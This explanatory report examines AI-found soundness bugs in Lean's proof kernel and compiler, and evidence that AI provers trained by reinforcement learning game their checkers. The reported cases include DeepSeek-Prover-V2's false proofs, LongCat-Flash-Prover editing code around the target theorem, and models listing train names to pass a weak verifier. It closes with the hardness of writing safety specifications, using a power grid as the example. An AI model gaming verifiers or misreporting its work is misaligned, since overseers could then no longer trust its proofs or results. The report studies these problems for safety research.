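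Someone or something therefore had to combine two unrelated bugs in two separately written programs. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so a fully updated nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

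On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported the official kernel's bug as #14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour and released it the same day. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, in the Lean Language Reference, acknowledges that the exploit worked even through Comparator, because the bad declaration survives being written out as text. Lean4lean had the bug too because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code, and a second kernel gives less protection when its author copied the difficult parts from the first.

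According to a comment on the wager, Kumar cheekily used the bug to launch a company whose product relies on Candle, a proof checker that he and others have proved correct. He was not trying to pass off a false result. The commenter adds that everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat.

### More kernel bugs in August

The case prompted a wider search. *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, in the Lean Language Reference, lists a second bug that could get a false proof past Comparator and several that could not. *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, in the same reference, describes fixes for two more errors in the kernel's logic and two faults in the software beneath it.

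One of the logical errors involved the kernel's stored results from earlier comparisons. The kernel repeatedly checks whether two expressions are equal by definition, and it stored the results to save time. If it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A as equal to C without comparing them. But A and C can fail the kernel's equality test even when the other two pairs pass. The result of a check could therefore depend on which comparisons the kernel had made before.

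For every inductive type, Lean's kernel generates an induction principle and a rule for computing with it, in separate passes. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, which preserves one exploit, a comparison made in both passes succeeds in one and fails in the other. As a result, the principle requires a function with four arguments, but the rule supplies only three. That inconsistency was enough to derive a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the problem after finding it with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two different exploits, both of which Nanoda rejected.

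Both the official kernel and Nanoda accepted a false proof that exploited the other logical error. To prevent certain abuses, the kernel must determine whether an expression is a proposition. When the official kernel could not do so, it returned "no" instead of reporting an error, and so skipped a safeguard. The proof was written against this single weakness in the official kernel, yet it passed both programs, whereas in the Collatz case they had failed for unrelated reasons. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug.

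The trusted base can extend beyond the kernel to the software it relies on, where Lean had two faults. The first was in memory management. Lean counts how many places are using each object in memory so that it can delete objects no longer in use. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make this count overflow, causing Lean to delete an object still in use, and could then exploit that error to prove `False`. The second fault was in GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Older versions gave wrong answers in rare cases, and some official Lean releases still included one of these versions. Both faults would remain even if the kernel's rules were mathematically perfect. A checker that uses neither Lean's memory management nor GMP would catch the resulting errors.

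### Fermat's Last Theorem by way of the compiler

The next false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exploited a mismatch between two versions of one of Lean's text-handling functions, not a bug in the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits described it in September in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The function extracts part of a string. If the requested position is extremely far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition, which the kernel uses, returns an empty string. The compiled version, which Lean runs for speed, returned the entire original string.

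Lean normally keeps compiled code out of proofs, but the tactic `native_decide` accepts the result of a compiled calculation as an axiom. Trail of Bits used the kernel to prove that a piece of text was empty and `native_decide` to prove that the same text was not, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the contradiction.

The kernel worked correctly, since the false assumption entered as an axiom and the conclusion follows from it. `#print axioms` reveals the extra axiom, and any contest that permits only Lean's three standard axioms would reject the proof. Lean users had reported at least two similar contradictions in late 2025, one in arithmetic on 64-bit integers, and regard the tactic as a known risk.

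Trail of Bits came across the fault while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers proposed a fix for the most dangerous part, a memory-handling error, within about 90 minutes of the report and merged it within about three hours. Fixing the mismatch between the two definitions took five days.

The case matters to anyone who wants to prove things about running software. Mathematicians can avoid `native_decide` if they accept slower proofs, but an engineer who proves a Lean program correct and then runs it still has to rely on the compiler, because the machine runs the compiled version.

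### What the number of bugs can tell us

Soundness bugs are much older than AI search. HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar, four of the best-known proof assistants, all had them before language models could look for any. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, declined to gloat about the Collatz case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, and added that for all he knew "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow". Sozeau and colleagues, who built a verified checker for most of Rocq's logic, wrote in 2020 that users had found about one critical bug in Rocq a year. If Stérin's seven proofs of `False` each came from a separate bug of that kind, one AI-assisted search found about as many as users had been finding in seven years.

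The number of reported bugs depends heavily on who is looking and with what tools, so it doesn't show that Rocq is less reliable than Lean, or that Lean became less reliable in the summer of 2026. The August caching bug, for example, was already present in Lean 4.28.0, five releases before the one that people attacked in August. It was therefore probably in the kernel for which Stérin's search had found nothing. The kernel had not got worse between March and August, but stronger models and more people were examining it.

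The count also depends on what qualifies. The notes for the 10 August release list twelve changes to the kernel and its surroundings. Four of them fix what Lean's developers call soundness bugs, and only two of those could get a false proof past Comparator. Including a soundness issue in the module system and a possible issue with dangling variables would raise the four to six. Reports may also overlap. *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, in the Lean Language Reference, credits "AI adversarial testing" with finding three kernel soundness issues, which may include some that the August releases had already fixed.

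A long list of bugs can be a good sign if each one led to a repair and a permanent test. Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs dozens of Lean checkers on the same files, had collected 97 invalid proofs by late November 2026. Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97. This is evidence that the known holes are closed, but it is weaker evidence about unknown ones, because developers could have used the collection to fix most of the checkers that do well on it.

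This rate of discovery is tolerable for a contest. Of the cases above, only DeepSeek's involved a developer claiming credit for invalid proofs, and organisers could correct a scoreboard afterwards. It is less tolerable for a verifier that decides whether an AI system may act, because a single unfixed bug can let a false proof through if the proof happens to use it, and the action may be over before anyone reports the bug. The safety of such a verifier depends on whether an unknown bug remains and how hard it is to reach, and the number of bugs already repaired is little evidence of either. Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator will deceive experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours. Both expect AI systems to find more soundness bugs.

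## Do AI provers seek out these faults or stumble on them?

People found several of the recent bugs in Lean's kernel by using AI systems to look for them. This shows that current models can find such bugs when asked, but a safety guarantee depends on what a prover does when its only task is to get a proof accepted.

### How the known faults came to light

Tristan Stérin, Patrick Hulin and Ramana Kumar each used an AI model to hunt for faults in a proof checker and made the result public. Their cases show that models can find such faults, but not whether a model would use one without being asked. The same is true of the compiler fault behind the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Trail of Bits came across while reviewing code.

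DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is different because nobody asked it for a false proof. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Ammanamanchi and colleagues take the case as a sign that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that raises their score.

There is some evidence that one prover used a fault habitually. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, cite DeepSeek's technical report as showing that the smaller model's false proofs repeatedly combined the `apply?` command with a few particular lemmas about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. Such an odd combination is unlikely to keep turning up by chance.

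A habit need not involve recognizing that the proof is false, however. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a Lean forum discussion of the case opened by GasStationManager (2025), Jason Rute replied that nobody there had seen the model's reasoning, and that the step might have looked legitimate in it. The false miniF2F proof gives him some support, because the model used `apply?` where it was trying to prove a true statement, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. A person stuck there might have typed the same command.

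The bugs that OpenAI reported in August 2026 are the hardest to classify. Max, one of the two bettors in the Lean wager, is unsure whether OpenAI looked for all of them or found some because a model was already using them to earn reward. The second possibility would be far more worrying, because it would mean that a prover had learned to exploit bugs in Lean's kernel itself, not just in the software around it.

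### How rare errors become common

*Optimization pressure* is the tendency of search or training to find whatever the scoring rule accepts, whether or not that result was intended. Search creates this pressure just by keeping accepted attempts and discarding rejected ones.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose each attempt at a theorem yields an honest proof with probability p, and a false proof that the checker accepts with probability e. The false share of accepted proofs is then e / (p + e). Let e be 0.0001, or one attempt in 10,000:

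| Theorem (illustrative) | p | e | False share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| Very hard | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 91% |
| False | 0 | 0.0001 | 100% |

The checker is equally reliable in all three rows. Only the difficulty of the theorem changes, and false proofs are most common for the harder theorems, where people most want a machine's help.

Repeated attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts a proof of a false theorem. If that chance is 0.0001 per attempt, the chance that it accepts at least one of 8,192 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^8192, or about 56%. That number of attempts is realistic, since *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists it for DeepSeek's largest prover on miniF2F. The calculation treats attempts as independent, but attempts by the same model tend to resemble each other, which would usually lower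 the chance for any one theorem.

Vamshi and Yang's data show a similar pattern in a real prover. They ran the 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the 659 problems of PutnamBench, once with plain sampling and once with a tree search that spends more attempts on promising lines. They then used `#print axioms` to check every accepted proof for a hidden `sorry`.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems "solved" | Of these, false |
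|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 (31%) |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 (44%) |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 (41%) |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 (43%) |

With plain sampling, quadrupling the number of attempts added one valid solution and four false ones. On miniF2F, where the same model solved between 75% and 83% of the problems, the audit found no false proofs.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved only 18 to 36 of the PutnamBench problems, and none of its accepted proofs contained a hidden `sorry`. DeepSeek's model also produced no successful false proofs on LeanPhysBench, a physics benchmark where it solved at most 16.5% of problems. Vamshi and Yang suspect that it lacked the formal physics knowledge to build the surrounding code the exploit needs. So e varies with the prover and the subject, and may be close to zero for some combinations.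 The PutnamBench figures come from single runs.

### What training does to the error rate

Search leaves e alone and only changes which proofs people see. Training on accepted proofs raises e itself.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result about an idealised form of reinforcement learning, in which the model maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Such training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a given problem by the same factor, so false and honest proofs both become more common while their ratio stays the same. For the very hard theorem in the table, training until every attempt is accepted would raise the chance of an honest proof (p) from 0.00001 to about 0.09, and the chance of a false one (e) from 0.0001 to about 0.91.

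Real training differs from this ideal because a network uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns on one affects the others. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

At the start of training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%, because an answer that earned reward on one problem failed on the other 63. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the figure ended at 16% on average, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points. At the two highest learning rates, training made wrong answers more common even when each problem had its own,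 so the learning rate matters too.

By this reasoning, a misstated theorem is less dangerous in training than a soundness bug, because a proof that exploits it usually works on only one problem. A soundness bug is like the shared wrong answer, since the same trick proves anything. Nobody has shown that the toy result carries over to large provers. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model at least occasionally finds it, so a bug that needs an elaborate metaprogram is much safer than one that a common tactic triggers.

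The clearest case in a real prover is LongCat-Flash-Prover itself, a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan. Around the 80th step of its reinforcement learning, the pass rate on training problems suddenly shot up. Wang and colleagues traced the jump to their judging program. It checked that each file compiled and that the target theorem kept its original definition, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem, including imports and helper definitions. They wrote a stricter check and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

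| Proofs that pass | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
| Compilation and the theorem check | 999 | 702 |
| Both of these and the stricter check | 286 | 499 |

Of the 999 proofs that satisfied the old judge, 71% failed the stricter check. The model trained with the old reward also produced far fewer valid proofs than the one trained with the new reward, so the tricks had displaced real proving. The new reward did not eliminate the tricks, since 29% of the proofs that would have satisfied the old judge still failed the stricter check after 16 training steps.

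*LLMs Gaming Verifiers: RLVR can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment outside theorem proving. RLVR stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", in which a program does the scoring. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the intended task.

The task was to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak verifier checked only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stronger verifier renamed the trains and checked again, which made such lists fail without affecting real rules.

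The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. Under the weak verifier, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then diverged, ending about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. Under the strong verifier, almost no gap appeared. Only the verifier differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that the weak one caused the shortcuts.

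Tests of released models give weaker support for the same conclusion. On 1,000 such tasks, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Olmo 3 32B took none, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had longer reinforcement learning training, took 13.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a study that fixed its main analyses in advance, provides the main counter-evidence. Zhang trained small models to write Python programs for 250 tasks. In one arm the reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and in the other from a separate set of about 105. The original tests accepted many wrong programs, but the rate at which the main model's wrong programs earned reward started at its long-run level and did not grow over 400 steps. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. On new tasks, the two arms finished within 0.2 percentage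 points of each other.

The two sets of results are compatible. Zhang's wrong programs looked like honest attempts that each happened to pass the few tests for its own task, so there was no general trick to learn. Listing trains by name, by contrast, works on every train problem. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why earlier studies disagree. Model size and the length of training may matter too, since Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the gap in Helff and colleagues' run took 250 steps to appear. On present evidence, training amplifies some faults and leaves others unchanged, so the claim that provers will exploit *any* loophole is too strong.

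It is hard to tell from a training run's own data whether a prover is seeking out faults or stumbling on them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for its mathematical model of training, that even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting errors the verifier has accepted, so somebody has to audit a sample of answers by other means. Meituan's team noticed the problem because the pass rate jumped, and a slower rise would have looked like progress.

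GasStationManager made the same complaint about provers in 2025, that training rewards them for breaking the checker and nobody gets a warning when they succeed. One remedy proposed in the discussion is to plant *canaries*, theorems known to be false, among the training problems. With the invented numbers above, one canary would expose the fault 56% of the time after 8,192 attempts, and ten would expose it more than 99.9% of the time. But Rute pointed out that a model might not attempt an obviously false theorem the way it attempts a doubtful one. GasStationManager also worried that developers who discard every model that proves a canary might end up with one that avoids canaries.

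### A training loop that trusts whatever it can prove

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a training loop of this general kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, to build an expert-level reasoning system that could do much of the work of verification. A translation model turns informal mathematics into formal statements, and a prover tries to prove them. If the prover succeeds, and the formal statement helps to prove other statements in the way its informal counterpart does, the translation counts as correct and becomes training data for the translation model. The prover can train on its own successful proofs.

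The first condition selects for statements that are easy to prove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 translations are faithful, 10 are too weak and 10 are impossible to prove. If the prover can prove 20% of the faithful ones and 80% of the weak ones, 16 faithful and 8 weak translations pass. Weak translations made up a tenth of the original set but make up a third of those that pass, and the translation model then trains on that mixture.

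The usefulness condition discourages these faults, and it is a better safeguard than it may seem. A vacuous theorem is nearly useless because nobody can ever meet its assumptions to apply it. A theorem that is too weak will often fail to support the next result.

Errors that the translator makes consistently can still get through. If it always writes the water tank's "remaining room" as subtraction on natural numbers, the claim that the remaining room is never below zero is trivially true and supports every later theorem that cites it. A false statement that gets past a faulty checker passes this test even more easily, because it can help prove anything. The loop therefore selects for translations that are provable and fit together, even if they don't quite mean what the originals mean.

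Two experiments suggest that it matters whether an AI seeks out faults or stumbles on them. *FormaRL* (2025) describes a translator trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined a syntax check and a language model's judgement of whether the translation matched the original's meaning. Removing either part of the reward led to severe reward hacking. A manual review of 100 samples from training with the full reward found no evidence of it.

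*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes a loop that revises translations in response to feedback, without retraining the model. Compared with a single general critique, the full set of feedback raised the share of ProofNet problems that passed the prover from 66.8% to 91.4%, and the share of faithful translations from 58.8% to 75.6%. The pass rate also rose more than faithfulness on a set of everyday inferences in English, where it reached 99.7% and faithfulness rose to only 63.3%.

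Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the general problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. That could help with a finished system and a single specification, but a prover in a training loop always has another theorem to prove. They would also start the loop with some translations that humans have verified. The prover would have no way to act on the outside world, so a mistranslated theorem would do no harm there. The danger comes later, if people use the same translation model to write safety specifications.

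### Dalrymple's claim about kernels, and a bet

Dalrymple also directs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, he said he hoped AI companies would use the programme's open-source tools to train their models. He argued that feedback from a trusted kernel is "much harder for an AI system to 'reward hack'" than test results, because a proof has to cover all cases, not just the tested ones.

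This claim is convincing as a comparison with tests. Three tests per task let through many of Zhang's wrong programs, and a proof of a correct specification would have excluded them. None of the training cases above involved a kernel error either. DeepSeek's false proofs never reached Lean's kernel, and LongCat-Flash-Prover got around the judging program. But the claim covers only the kernel, while a model trains against the whole pipeline. Both models trained on rewards from Lean, and one of them still learned to produce mostly invalid proofs.

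Max and Thomas's wager, from September 2026, puts a related question to the test. Max wins if, within a year of their announcement, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets three conditions:

- it passes Lean's judging program, Comparator;
- at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it on the Lean forum, for example because it claims a significant result;
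- it still takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed, because of either a subtle misstatement or a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean.

The loser pays $256 to a charity of the winner's choice.

Max argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving. He also argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason Lean should be an exception. He works in computer security, where attackers have exploited even the physics of memory chips, and he doubts that the Lean community will catch every bug.

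Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, agrees that some models will cheat, but he is betting that people will notice quickly. Lean gives investigators many ways to inspect a proof, and an exploit that gets past one tends to be caught by another. The code an exploit needs usually looks suspicious. Comparator also passes each proof along as inert text, so experts can examine it without running any of the attacker's code. Thomas worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, and admits that he has given little thought to misstated theorems.

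The bet runs until September 2027, so Thomas cannot win before then. Kumar's Collatz "disproof" came before the bet and does not count.

Neither outcome would settle Dalrymple's claim. Max could win because of a misstated theorem, even if the kernel were flawless. Since nobody discusses proofs from training on a forum, Thomas could win even if provers in training were fooling their checkers every day. Thomas's case depends on experts who have a reason to be suspicious and two days to look. A verifier that must approve an AI system's next action may not have that time or any reason for suspicion.

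## Does a safety specification have the same weakness as a theorem statement?

A guarantee covers only what is written in the safety specification, even if the checker is flawless and the prover never looks for loopholes. Theorem statements have the same limit, and the people who write them for benchmarks often get them wrong. How much harder a safety specification is to get right depends on how much it is meant to cover.

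### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
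| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | Formal rules built from parts that AI writes and humans audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety, which take great effort to express |
| 7 | A complete formal account of everything humans might want, in every context |

The water tank's limit, x ≤ M, belongs at Level 3. Engineers routinely write specifications of this kind, for instance to keep a robot from colliding with things or to keep a drone inside a safe region. A Level 4 specification might forbid injuring anyone and rely on a neural network to recognise injuries, so the proof would be only as reliable as the network.

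Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that safety is hard to specify in open-ended settings. Their example is a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the rule needs a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful avoids that need, but it requires reading beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about whether a given person has come to harm.

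A common workaround is to use a proxy, something that usually accompanies harm but is easier to define and measure. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that Goodhart's law applies to such proxies, so a specification may have to be highly accurate, especially if the system is good at planning.

### A power grid, one loophole at a time

In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the ARIA programme she directs, Ammann names balancing an energy grid as one use. A grid is a good test of specifications because its main dangers involve physical quantities that engineers know how to measure.

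Suppose that two lines, each with a rating of 100 megawatts (MW), carry power from a station to a town that needs 150 MW. An AI system controls the station and the switches. The first draft of its specification is that no line may ever carry more than its rating:

|F₁| ≤ 100 and |F₂| ≤ 100

Here F₁ and F₂ are the flows on the two lines. A controller that disconnects every customer satisfies the specification, since both flows are then zero. Like the controller that drains the water tank, it is also easier to prove safe than a useful controller.

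The obvious repair, requiring that supply always meet demand, fails if "demand" means what the town's meters record. A disconnected town records no demand, so the controller can go on supplying nothing. The engineers have to define demand as what customers would use if they were connected. Nobody can measure that during a blackout, so the specification relies on a forecast, which may be wrong.

The new rule also concerns only the total. The controller could generate 150 MW, cut off a district that needs 10 MW, and store the surplus in a battery. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with grid operators, guards against this by counting both a shortfall in total generation and any part of the grid that has become separated from the rest as violations. The town's engineers could go further and write a rule for every customer, but they would have to update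 the rules whenever the network changed.

A customer may receive the right amount of power at a voltage that ruins their appliances, so real operators must keep voltage within a safe range. Someone developing a controller in simulation could easily forget this. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the simulator handles voltage in a well-known series of competitions for grid-control agents. A specification without voltage limits could therefore pass every test in those competitions.

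With voltage limits added, the controller can still run the grid so that one fault overloads it. Each line normally carries 75 MW, which is within its rating, but if one fails, the other has to carry 150 MW. Operators typically follow the *N-1* standard, which requires the grid to stay secure after the loss of any single component. If the engineers add N-1, the two lines together can deliver at most 100 MW, but the supply rule still requires 150 MW. No controller can satisfy both rules, so the verifier would reject every one.

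The town can pay for a third line, or the engineers can let the controller cut off 50 MW of customers after a fault. That exception partly reopens the first loophole, and somebody has to decide when the controller may use it and which customers it may cut off.

Extra rules also make a controller harder to train. When Marchesini and colleagues penalised agents on a small grid for overloading lines or losing supply, the agents failed to control the grid effectively and still often exceeded the limits. They overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without the constraints, perhaps because they never learned the basic task. Blocking these agents, as a verifier would have done, is safe but leaves the town without a controller.

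### How regulators wrote the exception

US grid planners have faced the same choice. The Federal Register (2013) records how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) dealt with planners who met their performance limits by planning to cut off customers after a single fault, including customers the fault would not have affected.

FERC had asked for a clearer rule in 2007. In 2011 NERC, the organisation that drafts the standards, proposed to allow such plans if planners documented them and held an open stakeholder process. FERC sent the draft back in 2012 because the draft did not define when planners could use the exception. It then proposed to reject a second draft with similar wording. The version FERC approved in October 2013 caps the planned cut at 75 MW and lists eight kinds of information that planners must give stakeholders. If the cut exceeds 25 MW, planners must also make sure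 that local regulators do not object, and NERC must check for wider effects on reliability. The imaginary town's 50 MW exception would need this extra review.

One grid operator, MISO, complained that the review by local regulators added complexity and administrative burden without benefit. It also said the wording didn't make clear which authorities counted or what "does not object" meant. FERC disagreed, since it expected planners to use the exception rarely, but it ordered a report on how they used it. FERC also noticed a new gap in the standard, which could leave planned maintenance outages of important facilities out of the planning studies. By April 2020 there was a later version of the standard, and NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Erratum* (2020) sought a correction to it.

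Specialists who knew their system well took about six years to settle one footnote. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to write a Level 6 specification quickly, though the gap was found and repaired.

Overly strict rules create pressure for exceptions of this kind, and training can create similar pressure. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaVerus, a system for producing verified programs. The system includes a step that tries to satisfy each specification with a trivial program, because a model rewarded for verified code otherwise learns to weaken the specification.

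### What mathematicians can check

A mathematician who doubts a formal definition of prime numbers can test it on 2, 9 and 11, and try to prove a known theorem from it. If the definition is wrong, it will probably soon give an answer that every colleague recognises as wrong. Mathematicians sometimes disagree about what a problem means, as Erdős Problem 124 showed, but they usually have a text to argue about and many known results to test it against.

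Even so, some errors remain. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a reviewer with experience in Lean checked the formal program specifications of 300 reference problems against their English descriptions. The project confirmed errors in 22 of the problems (7.3%). The reviewer found 21 of these, and an attempt to prove the program correct exposed only one. The easy problems had the highest error rate, 9.7%, so short and simple statements aren't necessarily correct.

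There is no description of "harm" to compare a specification with. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that even for ordinary software, the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. A public system such as a power grid has many users who want different things. Ammann treats this as a research problem in its own right and wants methods for groups to deliberate over acceptable risks and combine their preferences, which theorem statements don't require.

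Grid engineers at least know the main ways grids fail and can write a condition for each. People who deploy an AI system in a new setting have no such list, and they may discover that a condition was missing only after damage occurs.

### Specifications that leave nothing to optimise

One of several replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is to require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. In the grid, once every line is within its rating, the controller gains nothing by reducing the flow further.

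This helps with proxies that become dangerous only at extremes. It does not help if the bad action already fully satisfies the specification, as disconnecting the town does. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) reports a real example with a software lock, which should let processes take turns using a shared resource. The AI model Fable wrote a formal description of a lock that never releases the resource. The description satisfied the safety property, because two processes could never hold the resource at once.

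The controller's task also creates optimization pressure. If its owners want low costs, it will search for the cheapest action that the specification permits. If the specification does not require any supply, that action is to generate nothing.

### Conservative and system-level conditions

Another reply is to use *conservative* conditions, which are stricter than safety requires. For example, the engineers might limit each line to 80% of its rating. This is sensible protection against an inaccurate gauge, but it doesn't supply a missing rule, so disconnecting everyone would still satisfy the limit.

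Much broader, more conservative conditions could cover dangers that nobody has listed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. That would rule out the blackout, but it would also prevent a grid controller from doing its job.

Ammann suggests a less drastic condition, an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. A controller that cuts off a healthy town would fail it. But if a storm is about to cut off all 150 MW, a controller that needlessly disconnects 140 MW looks better than doing nothing. Somebody still has to define a harmful outcome, too.

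Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend specifying the behaviour of a whole system where its parts are too hard to specify. Correct recognition of a pedestrian may be impossible to define formally, but a rule about how far a car must stay from people is much easier to write. This approach is convincing where the danger is a physical quantity such as distance, flow or voltage. It helps less with a chatbot's advice, and it does not make the list of conditions complete, since the grid rules applied to the whole system from the start and still had gaps.

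### Asking about cases where two drafts differ

AI could also help people write specifications, for example by generating cases that one draft allows and another forbids. Most people find it easier to judge a case than a formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a system that works this way. It keeps a list of every formula consistent with the user's answers so far, picks two that classify some sequence of events differently, and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one formula.

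In their example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. One draft requires a delivery at some point after every pickup, and the other also forbids a second pickup in between. The system shows the user the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver", which only the first draft allows. The user rejects the sequence, which eliminates that draft.

In the experiments, the method identified all 36 target rules when it compared every rival formula. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of only 6.2 more questions when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 in more realistic environments, even with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. But the "user" was a program that already knew the right rule, and the right rule was always among the candidates. If no draft of the grid specification mentions voltage, comparing the drafts will not produce a question about it.

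Drafts by different AI models may well share an omission. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) warns that even different language models tend to make correlated errors. Choosing the most popular draft can then preserve the mistake.

There is also some evidence from real users. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they differ, and asks the developer which outputs are right. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the effect was large. These developers could recognise a correct output, but it is harder to tell whether a plan for a power grid will hurt anyone.

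### Who audits the specification?

People still make the final decision in all of these methods. Ammann expects that as proving gets cheaper, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme is funding tools that show human auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

Auditors will need the help. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people formal rules for an agent in a simple game of capture the flag, and asked whether the rules would keep the agent safe and let it finish its task. Accuracy averaged 45%. Participants tended to approve whatever they saw, so they did worse on invalid rules, which a safety audit exists to catch, than on valid ones.

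People also have trouble writing down what they want. In a user study on arranging objects, *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) found that participants' written specifications differed from what they had intended. Inferring the specification from demonstrations was more reliable. For a power grid, however, most available demonstrations would be records of normal operation, with few examples of the emergencies that matter most.

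Experts miss gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But it did not require the result to include *all* the common elements, so an empty list satisfies it, much as a disconnected town satisfies the first grid specification. An automated check exposed the gap by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and testing whether the specification still accepted them. To use this check on a safety specification, someone would first need a good collection of outcomes and a way to know which were acceptable.

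AI reviewers are improving, although the results depend on the model and the task. Amster and colleagues tested them on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal version, some with deliberate errors. All 182 faulty examples in Dafny, a language for verified programs, passed verification. A single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 79.6% and 84.0% across four formal languages, where the score is the average of its accuracy on faithful pairs and its accuracy on faulty pairs.

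The researchers then had one model translate the formal version back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare the two English texts. This raised the scores to between 87.9% and 93.1%, mostly by reducing false alarms. On the Lean problems, the two-step method caught 88.4% of the faulty statements, while a single call given a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors caught 95.9%. A stronger model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored above 91% in every language with a single call.

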